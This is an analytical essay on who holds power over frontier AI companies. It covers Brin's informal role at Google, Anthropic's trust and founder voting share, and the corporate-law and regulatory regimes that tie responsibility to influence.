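Hassabis has been Brin's most prominent supporter, and praised his programming in an interview with Fortune in February 2026. *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from that interview that the founders' involvement was helping to push the company's technical limits and secure the resources for training the largest models. Hassabis also said that Google was recovering the "shipping culture" of 10 to 15 years earlier, when it took calculated risks and released products quickly.

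An anonymous DeepMind engineer is probably a better witness, because someone who criticises the company's leaders to a reporter has little reason to flatter one of them. The engineer told Nolan that staff see Brin "being incredibly hands-on, working hard on stuff", and reported never having seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area. Google said that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. Staff may well respect a founder who reads their code more than an executive they rarely meet, and the founder may understand their problems better.

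Brin can also get decisions made quickly in a company of about 200,000 people, because people don't want to refuse him. Business Insider reported that his influence grew partly because he could cut through bureaucracy and obtain resources, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Google seems to have needed someone who could do both. Four of Cai's sources said that bureaucracy made Google slower than its rivals at releasing models. Two said that a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too few resources for coding.

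But Pichai could have ended it too, and he is accountable for the result. If Gemini's leaders could not agree on how to divide their chips, the obvious remedy was to give one of them the right to decide, and Google did so in August. Brin's ability to get around the bureaucracy was most valuable while nobody had clear authority over these disputes. Now that Kavukcuoglu has the final say, Brin could slow the lab down by reopening his decisions.

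### What Gemini's record can and cannot show

Gemini's results have gone up and down while Brin has been involved. Gemini 3 overtook its rivals in November 2025, and OpenAI declared a "code red" in response. Anthropic and OpenAI soon moved ahead again. In May 2026 Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised it for June, but it missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still unreleased in early August. By then Google's strongest available model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Google released Gemini 4 in the autumn, and some independent evaluators rated its most capable version highly.

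If Brin deserves credit for Gemini 3, he is also partly responsible for the trouble that followed. One engineer told Nolan that it began in the summer of 2025, when Google focused on protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding. By then Brin had been working with the Gemini team for about two years, and he had sent his memo a few months earlier. There is no public record of what he thought about coding that summer, so it is unclear whether he missed the problem like everyone else or saw it and lost the argument.

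The cause of Gemini 4's success is just as hard to identify. The model came after Brin's push on coding, but also after a change of leadership, and Google had said it was already training the model by August. Measuring Brin's effect would require comparing projects he supported with similar ones he left alone, and Google publishes no such comparison.

The 60-hour week may have done harm as well. The engineer who blamed the neglect of coding had worked such weeks for a long time, and said that constantly telling people to do so "usually doesn't work that well" because they burn out. The engineer did not blame Brin's memo for this. Employees also gave other reasons for the many departures, including large offers from rivals and the chance to join companies that were about to go public. But if the advice contributed to burnout, managers had to deal with the resignations, and nobody had the job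 of asking Brin whether the advice had been good.

### Who approves a release

Google's public statements do not make clear who decides that a model is safe enough to release. Kavukcuoglu's final say on major decisions presumably covers releases, but the spokesperson did not mention them specifically. Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, oversees the teams in charge of "responsible AI development" and co-chairs Google's Trust & Compliance Council. In its reply to the investors who wanted a committee to oversee AI, the board wrote that the company considers the risks and benefits of new technologies before releasing them, but it did not name a person or body that must approve a model.

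None of these statements gives Brin a role in approving releases, but they don't quite rule one out. Replying to another proposal, about AI-generated misinformation, the board wrote that the internal committees overseeing how Google manages AI risks include members of its senior management "and our Board". It did not say which directors. Alphabet could settle whether Brin is one of them by publishing the names. If he is, he helps to judge the safety of models whose development he has been trying to speed up.

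Even a strict release approval process would do little to check Brin's reported influence. He is said to affect what teams work on and where computing power goes, months before a model comes up for release. Recursive self-improvement makes this problem worse, because Google could use a system internally to improve its AI without ever releasing that system. Review would have to begin when a large share of the chips moves to such work.

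Google could give Brin an official post, as OpenAI did when it put Brockman in charge of products. Staff would then know which decisions were his, and Pichai would have a clear right to ask him for reasons. But Brin could still help replace the board that Pichai answers to, and he would keep his board seat and his votes even if he were dismissed from the post. It would probably help more if Kavukcuoglu told the Risk and Compliance Committee each time a founder asked him to move substantial staff or computing power, and what he decided. The committee could not remove Brin, but its three members could ask him to explain himself without Pichai or Page in the room.

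## Anthropic's trust and its founders' controlling share

Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet through shares with extra votes, but no document sets out what Brin may do with the influence they give him. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has tried to write down in advance who holds power over the company. It did so mainly with two special shares, neither of which entitles its holder to any money. An independent trust uses one to choose most of the directors. The company's seven co-founders jointly hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its stock-market listing, describes both shares. The company's stock began trading on November 19.

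### The trustees and their powers

Anthropic, like OpenAI Group, is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to help Anthropic balance that purpose against the interests of its shareholders and of other people the company affects.

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. Richard Fontaine, another trustee, heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined on July 9, 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October.

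Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its management and investors, and says they hold no equity in the company. The ban on equity covers stock that trustees hold directly, so they can presumably own a fund that includes Anthropic among hundreds of companies.

Under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out. They can elect and remove four of the seven directors, and they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks. Days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust could also block important decisions under terms that Anthropic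 had not disclosed.

The company's charter at the time suggests that any such block would be indirect. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The blogger presumed that the notice was meant to let the trust try to stop the action through its directors. If so, the trustees can prevent an action only if the directors they chose agree with them or they have time to choose others.

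### How the trust gained a majority and lost it

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, the trustees could not yet choose most of the board. Their share of the seats would grow with time and fundraising, reaching a majority within four years. They first chose the technology executive Jay Kreps, who became a director in 2024. They later chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and loops inferred by elimination that they also chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. His appointment gave the trust's appointees four of the seven seats.

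The majority lasted only a few weeks, because Kreps resigned in May and the trust had still not replaced him on October 7. That left three trust appointees and three other directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months, Dario Amodei could have defeated the trust's appointees on most questions even if they all agreed. The trustees still had the right to a majority and could have restored it by filling the seat.

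### The founders' share

The trust's share gives it no vote on other shareholder matters, and until 2026 the founders had no extra voting power either. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic planned to give its leaders extra voting power for the first time. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the change.

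Anthropic's single Class F share belongs to a holding company called Founder LLC, whose seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Ben Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member, although Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people often call him a co-founder. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "It's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder." Mann may have as much influence over Anthropic's research as some of the seven, but he has no vote in Founder LLC.

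The holding company decides by majority, so any four of the seven founders can direct the whole 50.1%, as Wise (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The Amodeis need only two of the other five to agree with them. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, so the Class A holders settle the question.

The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their vote. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each owns about 240 million shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote. A founder could give away up to 98% and still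 have a say, whereas Page and Brin would lose votes if they sold their stock. Issuing new stock doesn't dilute the Class F share of the vote either.

The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, if a majority of the remaining members still decides, two people could direct 50.1% of the vote when only three are left. The group might also be able to replace members who leave, since Reuters's account of a draft of the filing, reposted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), says that the extra votes begin to lapse when two or fewer co-founders "or their successors" remain.

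The listing also changed who elects directors to the three board seats that the trust does not control. Investors with preferred shares used to elect one of those directors. Now the founders and the Class A holders vote together on all three, and the founders' controlling share lets them decide the result. The prospectus warns Class A holders that they generally won't be able to affect an election "regardless of how they vote".

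| Position | Who appoints | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The board | The board |
| Four directors | The trust | The trust |
| Three other directors | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the vote held by the founders | Shareholders, with the same 50.1% |
| Trustees | The other trustees | The other trustees, at least by not re-electing them |
| Members of Founder LLC | The seven co-founders are the first members | A member can lose the place by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, or for "cause" |

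### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, but neither has a vote on its board. Both hold Class N shares, which carry the same economic rights as Class A shares but no votes except where the law requires them. For example, Delaware law lets a class of shareholders vote on charter changes that would worsen its shares' rights. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become voting Class A shares.

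This arrangement keeps rivals off the board, since Google develops Gemini and Amazon has its own models. It also resembles Microsoft's position at OpenAI, where influence came mostly from money and computing. Some of the rights FTC staff described in 2025, such as advance notice of important decisions, may belong to Amazon or Google, but the staff often did not say which company held them.

Anthropic depends heavily on its computing suppliers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and he expects it to need more. A supplier that large can get the company's attention without holding a vote. But Anthropic buys from more than one supplier, so Amazon and Google each have less power to dictate terms than Microsoft had when OpenAI could buy from nobody else.

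### If the trust's directors dismissed the chief executive

No one has yet tested how these powers work against each other. The hardest case would probably arise if the trust's four directors concluded that Dario Amodei had hidden a failed safety test from them and wanted to dismiss him, while the other six founders supported him.

If all four of the trust's board seats were filled, its directors could dismiss Amodei as chief executive in one meeting by four votes to three. The founders' 50.1% share would not help him, because shareholders do not vote on that position. If one of the trust's seats were empty and Amodei voted, the vote would be tied three to three and he would keep his job. The trustees would therefore want to fill every seat first. They could also replace any of their directors who became reluctant to dismiss him.

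The founders could not outnumber the trust's directors by adding seats, because the trust's appointees make up a majority of the board's authorised members, however many there are. They also could not vote those directors out without cause, because only the trust's share carries that power. They could try to use their majority to remove one for cause, but that requires a serious failing, and an honest disagreement about the chief executive would hardly count as one.

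The founders could, however, keep Amodei on the board. The trust's directors cannot remove a fellow director, and the founders' votes would re-elect him. He would probably keep his place in Founder LLC too, since the grounds for removal that Reuters found in the draft do not include being dismissed over a disagreement. A new chief executive would then answer to a board that still included Amodei and his sister, and would know that the siblings needed only two more founders to control 50.1% of the shareholder vote.

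The founders' strongest response would be to change the trust's terms. In 2023 Anthropic said that most changes would need the trustees' agreement, but that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust or its powers without the trustees. The charter in force before the listing had no such override, so loops concluded that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. He is presumably referring to the new Class E shares, which Anthropic issues to employees other than the co-founders and which carry votes on a few specified matters.

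If Mowshowitz is right, the employees would decide the outcome. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023, but they reversed a dismissal by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and Amazon and Google could offer them jobs, but the staff could also take part in a formal decision about the trust. A formal decision is more orderly and easier for outsiders to see. It also gives the trust's directors a reason to show staff the evidence for a dismissal straight away, which OpenAI's directors did not do. Some employees joined because of Anthropic's stated concern for safety and might well side with the directors, especially over a hidden test. Others would look at the share price, which would react to the news within minutes now that the company is listed.

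A walkout by the founders would be riskier for them than it was for Altman and Brockman. If four founders quit, the remaining three could keep the controlling share, but it would disappear if five quit and stayed away for 90 days. The founders would then have given up their formal power to use their informal power, and might regret it if the trust's directors refused to give way.

Customers have no vote, but they could move much of their spending to another company's models fairly quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A large business customer might delay a renewal until it knew who was in charge, but it would be pressing for stability and would probably not care much which side provided it.

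The trust's directors would very likely win at first, because a board can act in a day and changing the trust would take longer. Whether the dismissal lasted would depend on the staff. The directors would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's were in 2023, mainly because the trustees could replace a director who changed sides, as Ilya Sutskever did. Their position would still be weaker than the phrase "elects a majority of the board" suggests.

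### Whom the trustees answer to

In Mark Bovens's terms, the trustees are part of the forum that holds Anthropic's management to account. They can choose directors who will ask the chief executive to explain his decisions and dismiss him if his explanations are bad. It is much less clear who holds the trustees to account.

The trustees answer first to each other. Because each term lasts only a year, a trustee who neglected the work or grew too close to management could soon lose the seat. With four trustees, however, this depends on colleagues being willing to vote against someone they meet regularly. Such a group may also pick new members who resemble the old ones, a risk Jo Freeman would have recognised. OpenAI's nonprofit board has the same weakness.

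A lawsuit is a second, narrow way to hold the trustees to account. Anthropic set up the trust as a purpose trust, which serves an aim rather than particular people, so it has no ordinary beneficiaries who could sue a trustee for failing in their duties. Lawyers who worked on the design wrote in 2023 that the trust agreement gave the power to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. The right to sue therefore belongs mostly to those the trust is meant to restrain. No one has a clear right to sue on behalf of humanity, for whose benefit the trust exists.

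The trustees answer to whoever can change the trust. If the founders and staff together can overrule it, the trustees have to keep the confidence of at least one of those groups. This prevents five unelected people from running a very large company as they please, but it also makes the trust weakest when the founders and staff share a mistaken view.

### The critics' case

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, finds the structure fascinating but calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

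One trustee's career supports the second possibility. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But the ban on stock is meant to keep trustees from gaining anything by pleasing Anthropic, and a senior job can be worth far more than a few shares. A waiting period before a trustee could join the company would close this gap, and Cuéllar's move suggests that there was no long waiting period.

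Stubbs's case is weaker. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that, as an adviser to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he helped obtain access to several companies' AI models, including Claude, and that he left the role only weeks before joining the trust. Because he was acting for a customer, he had reason to negotiate firmly with Anthropic, and such work could be useful experience for a trustee.

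Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Its membership is evidence for his view. The prospectus promises trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees in 2023 but left the following year. The current trustees could hire advisers, and an outsider may ask better questions than a specialist who shares the founders' assumptions. Even so, they may struggle to tell when Anthropic's researchers are wrong about a risk, and in Aghion and Tirole's model the better-informed side usually gets its way.

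The directors whom the trust has chosen would have to do much of that work. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus, and Hastings was the lead independent director. None of them is an AI researcher either. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, chairs the board and sits on its nominating committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of the board. The trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for the exemption, as Reuters explained in an article that KSL carried as *Who controls powerful AI?*. Amodei can therefore sit on the committee only because of a trust that was meant to make the board more independent of the founders.

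It is also unclear who decides whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model, which is the decision that matters most for safety. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on this. The trust's directors could presumably pass a resolution requiring their approval, since the board oversees management. Until they do, they may hear of a release too late to stop it.

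### Anthropic's reply and the trust's record

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" rather than as neutral, and warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price. As examples of turning down money, it says that it gave only limited access to its Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. Anthropic defends allowing changes to the structure as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Frazier, too, thinks that changes would be difficult, because several parties would have to agree.

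The point about flexibility is fair. Nobody in 2023 could have known what a trust overseeing such a company would need to do ten years later, and a structure that no one can amend may lock in a mistake. The examples are less convincing as a defence of the trust, which matters most if the founders one day want to release something they shouldn't. The examples show that the founders were willing to restrain themselves, but not that the trustees asked for the restraint or could have imposed it.

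The trust's known record consists mostly of appointments. The trustees have chosen four directors and, since the first group, their own successors. They also contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, giving them a regular chance to disagree with management in public. There is no publicly known case of the trust removing a director, or of its directors outvoting the founders. As with OpenAI's safety committee, this might mean that the trustees are passive, or that management takes their advice before a dispute becomes public. The seat they left empty for months somewhat favours the first explanation, because trustees who expected to need their majority would have filled it sooner.

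### After the founders

The trust's share, unlike the founders', has no expiry date. Once the founders' controlling share expires, Class A holders will elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. By then the directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Investors who disliked the company's direction would need several years to replace their three directors, and the trust would still choose the other four.

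Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. No remaining shareholders would have enough votes to resist the trustees easily, and the trustees would still elect one another. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who does not share its mission acquires the trust's share. According to Reuters, the directors would then still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, though the new holder would choose most of the directors.

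## Laws and rules that attach responsibility to influence

Anthropic made its own arrangements for the trust and the founders' share, and some combination of founders, employees and trustees can change them. Outside the company, legislators and regulators have tried to tie responsibility to influence. Some laws treat a person who behaves like a director, or who controls a company through its shares, as if that person held office. Other rules make a company assign each important responsibility to a specific person in advance, so that nobody can later claim it was someone else's job.

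To compare these laws and rules, suppose a founder has given up every post at an AI company but still decides, in practice, which models the researchers train and how many chips each project gets. In one version the founder holds 10% of the votes, and in the other 35%.

### De facto and shadow directors

British law recognises two kinds of director who were never appointed. A de facto director does a director's work without the title, and a shadow director tells the board what to do without sitting on it.

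Judges decide whether someone is a de facto director by looking at what the person did. Neither their job title nor a sincere belief that they are not a director is decisive. Judges first use the company's governance structure to identify which decisions belong to the board alone. They then ask whether the person took part in those decisions on an "equal footing" with the directors. Someone who advises the directors, or whose approval they seek, is usually not a de facto director, because the directors still make the decision. Many people who meet Jo Freeman's test, which is whether others seek their approval, would therefore not count as de facto directors.

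In *Re Keeping Kids Company*, the High Court judge Falk (2021) applied these rules to a founder with a great deal of informal authority. Camila Batmanghelidjh founded the children's charity Kids Company and ran it as chief executive. She was an exceptional fundraiser but had no seat on the board. After the charity collapsed in 2015, the Official Receiver, who investigates failed companies, tried to have her and the trustees banned from serving as directors. Falk found that Batmanghelidjh had "significant influence but was not part of the ultimate decision-making structure". The trustees set the budget, insisted on hiring freezes and let a finance director's contract lapse against her wishes. She may sometimes have exceeded her authority, but the board supervised her throughout. The claims against her and the trustees both failed. Falk would not have banned her even if she had been a de facto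 director, according to the court's summary, *Official Receiver v Batmanghelidjh* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2021).

The law can hold people responsible for a company they run behind someone else's name. The Solicitors Journal's *Cavendish IP Solutions v On and On Consultants* describes a property company whose registered director managed the construction work and otherwise signed what he was given, while another man ran the finances and the business. The court held the second man liable as a director, although he was never registered as one.

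The imaginary founder falls between these two cases. Batmanghelidjh succeeded largely because the board supervised her, and no one supervises the founder. But choosing training projects is normally an executive's work, not a director's. The founder would run the greatest risk by ordering something so large that the company reserves the decision for the board, such as a training run costing billions of dollars, if the directors heard about it only afterwards. The number of votes the founder holds would not directly affect this risk.

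Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a shadow director is someone whose "directions or instructions" the directors are "accustomed to act" on. Professional advisers are exempt. In 2000, the Court of Appeal interpreted an equivalent definition broadly in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another*. It held that the definition was meant to identify people with "real influence" over a company's affairs, and that this influence need not extend to everything the company does. *Shadow directors*, by the law firm CMS, takes the ruling to mean that influence over the core activities is enough. Training models is a core activity of an AI company.

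It is still hard to become a shadow director. *Duties owed by shadow directors* (Witney, 2016) explains that the directors must habitually follow the person's instructions, and that the person must control at least a "governing majority" of them. The imaginary founder gives orders to researchers and may never instruct a director. The more completely a founder bypasses the board, the less likely the founder is to meet this test.

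Witney also describes cases in which courts refused to treat lenders as shadow directors, because the lenders were protecting their own money and the directors were free to turn them down. The same reasoning would probably have protected Microsoft in November 2023 if British law had applied, since OpenAI's directors could legally have ignored its opinions on candidates for the board. A board observer who only attends and comments would not be a shadow director either.

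The duties that shadow directors owe the company have not always been clear. In 2005 one judge held that the status did not by itself create a duty of loyalty. In 2013 another judge thought this went too far, and held that shadow directors normally owe a duty of good faith, at least in the instructions they give. Parliament changed the law in 2015 so that directors' general duties apply to shadow directors as far as they are capable of applying. Witney thought this left the position far from clear. The same reform lets a court ban a person who instructed just one director, if a court has already disqualified that director for the conduct in question. This covers people with much less power than someone who instructs a governing majority of the board, but only after serious misconduct.

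These remedies also come late. Kids Company collapsed in August 2015, and Falk gave judgment in February 2021 after a ten-week trial. The prospect of such a case might make a founder more careful, but a court is unlikely to intervene before a model has finished training.

### Delaware's test of control

Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI Group are all Delaware companies, so the state's definition of a controlling shareholder, rewritten in March 2025, matters more to them than British law. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Enacts Important Corporate Law Reforms* (2025) lists three ways to qualify. A shareholder can hold a majority of the votes in elections for directors, or have the right to choose directors who command a majority on the board. The third way is to hold at least a third of the votes and have managerial authority over the company, if the two together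 give the shareholder the power of a majority owner.

A founder with 10% of the votes therefore does not count as a controller, even if that founder completely directs the training of models. Before 2025, Delaware judges could find that someone with a small stake had actual control. In 2024, for example, a judge ruled that Elon Musk, with about 22% of Tesla's votes, had controlled the company for the purposes of his own pay deal. The state's supreme court later restored the pay. *Influence Without Control* (2026) argues that the reform lets investors arrange in advance whether they have control, which judges used to determine afterwards. A founder can now avoid a controller's duties by stopping at 33% of the votes.

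At 35%, the founder has enough votes, so the dispute would be over managerial authority. The law firm Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) describes the requirement as a "capacity" to exercise such authority, so a founder who rarely uses that authority might still qualify. A founder who decides what an AI company trains has power over its most important activity. But if executives run its finances, sales and hiring without the founder, a judge could reasonably conclude that the founder has less power than a majority owner.

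| Test | Founder with 10% of the votes | Founder with 35% of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| De facto director (UK) | Only if the founder takes decisions that belong to the board | The same |
| Shadow director (UK) | Only if most directors habitually follow the founder's instructions | The same, though the votes give directors more reason to obey |
| Controlling shareholder (Delaware) | No | Only if the founder also has managerial authority, and the two together match a majority owner's power |

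Sergey Brin, with 25.3% of Alphabet's votes, is not a controlling shareholder on his own. He and Larry Page together hold more than half, and the law treats shareholders as a control group if they act under an agreement or understanding. Voting the same way for years is some evidence of an understanding but doesn't prove one. At Anthropic, the trust seems to meet the definition of a controlling shareholder because it elects most of the board.

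*Contract Rights and Control* (2025) criticises the definition for focusing on the power to elect directors. Another section of Delaware's law lets a company sign a contract that gives a shareholder wide authority over matters the board would normally decide. Under such a contract, a founder with a 10% stake could have a formal right to direct training and still not count as a controlling shareholder.

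Lawyers also disagree about how much of the older law survives. Some professors argue that the new definition determines only who can use the 2025 law's safe harbours, procedures that protect a controller's deal from legal challenge. On their reading, judges could still find that a founder with a 10% stake has control and owes the duties that come with it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) calls that claim "jaw-dropping".

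A controller's duties exist mainly to stop him from enriching himself at other shareholders' expense, and have little to do with safety. The 2025 law also protects controllers, in that capacity, from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. A founder with 35% who diverted chips to another company he owned could be liable. But if he carelessly rushed a dangerous model into use and gained nothing improper from it, the other shareholders could not recover damages from him as a controller.

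### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to meet them. In Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies promise to "clearly define responsibilities for managing the systemic risks stemming from their models". A company is presumed to have done so if it makes four assignments:

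- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives in charge of research or products own the risks that their work creates, and can give managers below them responsibility for particular areas.
- At least one other executive, who does not run research or products, supports and monitors this work.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board or independent body whether the system is adequate.

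The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's safety committee looks like a body of the first kind. Koray Kavukcuoglu has the final say on Google DeepMind's major decisions, so he would be an obvious owner of Gemini's risks.

The code does not cover a founder who holds no post. It divides responsibility among the company's management body, its operational teams and its auditors, and defines the management body as one appointed under national law. A company can comply fully while someone outside that structure tells the responsible executive what to do. But the executive would have a new reason to resist, or at least to ask for the instruction in writing, because the company has recorded that the executive is responsible for managing the risk.

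Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was to gain enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, including the power to demand information, access models and order recalls. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company pays the fine, so an executive who neglected a responsibility faces only whatever discipline the employer imposes.

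Signatories tell the EU's AI Office how they allocate responsibility, but they have to publish only a summary of their safety framework, and only where that is necessary to deal with the risks. The public may therefore never learn who is responsible for what.

### Three lines of defence

The code's division of labour resembles one that banks and other large companies have used for years. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2022), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed adapting it to AI companies. The researchers and product managers who create a risk form the first line and must manage it. Specialists in risk, compliance and safety form the second line, which helps the first and challenges its decisions. Internal auditors form the third line, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports directly to the board.

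Schuett argued that AI companies often leave it unclear who is responsible for a risk, and that the model would expose gaps that every team assumes another team is covering. In a later paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, he added that auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive complaints from whistleblowers. OpenAI's former directors had neither source of information in 2023. An auditor could have asked the legal department directly whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review and recorded the answer.

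Auditors are also better placed than most people to notice an untitled founder's influence, because they can start from a decision, such as the transfer of several thousand chips, and trace who asked for it, even if the founder does not appear on the organisation chart. But they can only report what they find. If the founder sits on the board that receives the report, or can replace its members, the auditors need to report to a committee that excludes him, and even that committee may be unable to do much.

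Schuett also acknowledged that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is limited by auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. The last problem is severe in AI, where few people can judge whether a safety test is sound, and most of them could earn far more by building models.

### The Senior Managers Regime in British banking

British banks have the longest experience with naming responsible individuals. After the 2008 financial crisis and the rigging of the Libor interest rate, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or blaming collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms.

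Two regulators run the UK's Senior Managers Regime, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). They must approve senior managers before they take the job. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what the manager is in charge of. Each bank must also keep a responsibilities map, which combines these statements with the reporting lines and committees and should leave no important activity without an owner. The rules require every large bank to assign certain responsibilities to someone, such as preventing financial crime.

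If a bank breaks a rule, the regulators can penalise the senior manager in charge of the area where the breach happened. The regulators have to prove that the manager was responsible at the time and failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped this plan before the regime began. Managers therefore have good reason to keep records of what they knew and decided. In an AI company, a similar rule would encourage an executive to record a founder's request for more chips and the reasons for agreeing to it.

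In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation of the regime, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said that the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. Firms had a reason to answer favourably, because telling their regulator that their managers still behaved badly would have invited questions. A 2019 FCA review found that banks had taken the regime seriously, but that many could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

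Penalties have been rare.

| Date | Person | Reason | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays | Tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower | £642,430 |
| April 2023 | Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB | Did not take reasonable steps to oversee a supplier before a failed computer migration | £81,620 |
| June 2025 | Staley, who had by then left Barclays | Let the bank send the FCA a misleading letter, which he denied doing improperly | About £1.1 million and a ban from senior posts, upheld by a tribunal |

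Critics say nobody will fear a regime that so seldom punishes anyone. Defenders reply that most of the effect comes earlier, when regulators question a candidate for a post or a manager realises that only one person is responsible for a problem. Both could be right, and the number of penalties isn't enough to decide between them, because penalties could be rare either if the industry behaves well or if the regulator is timid. Staley's first case gives the critics some support. He had tried to identify a person who had complained anonymously to the board, yet he kept his job for more than three years after the fine.

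Abarca's case raises a different concern, that a named manager becomes a scapegoat. TSB's migration locked many customers out of their accounts, and the regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. Abarca was the only individual they fined, although the chief executive and the board had also approved the project. The PRA can reply that it had to prove Abarca's own failure to check properly that the supplier was ready. The danger is greater when a founder with no formal title pressures a manager, because the regulators could fine the manager for giving in and have no case against the founder.

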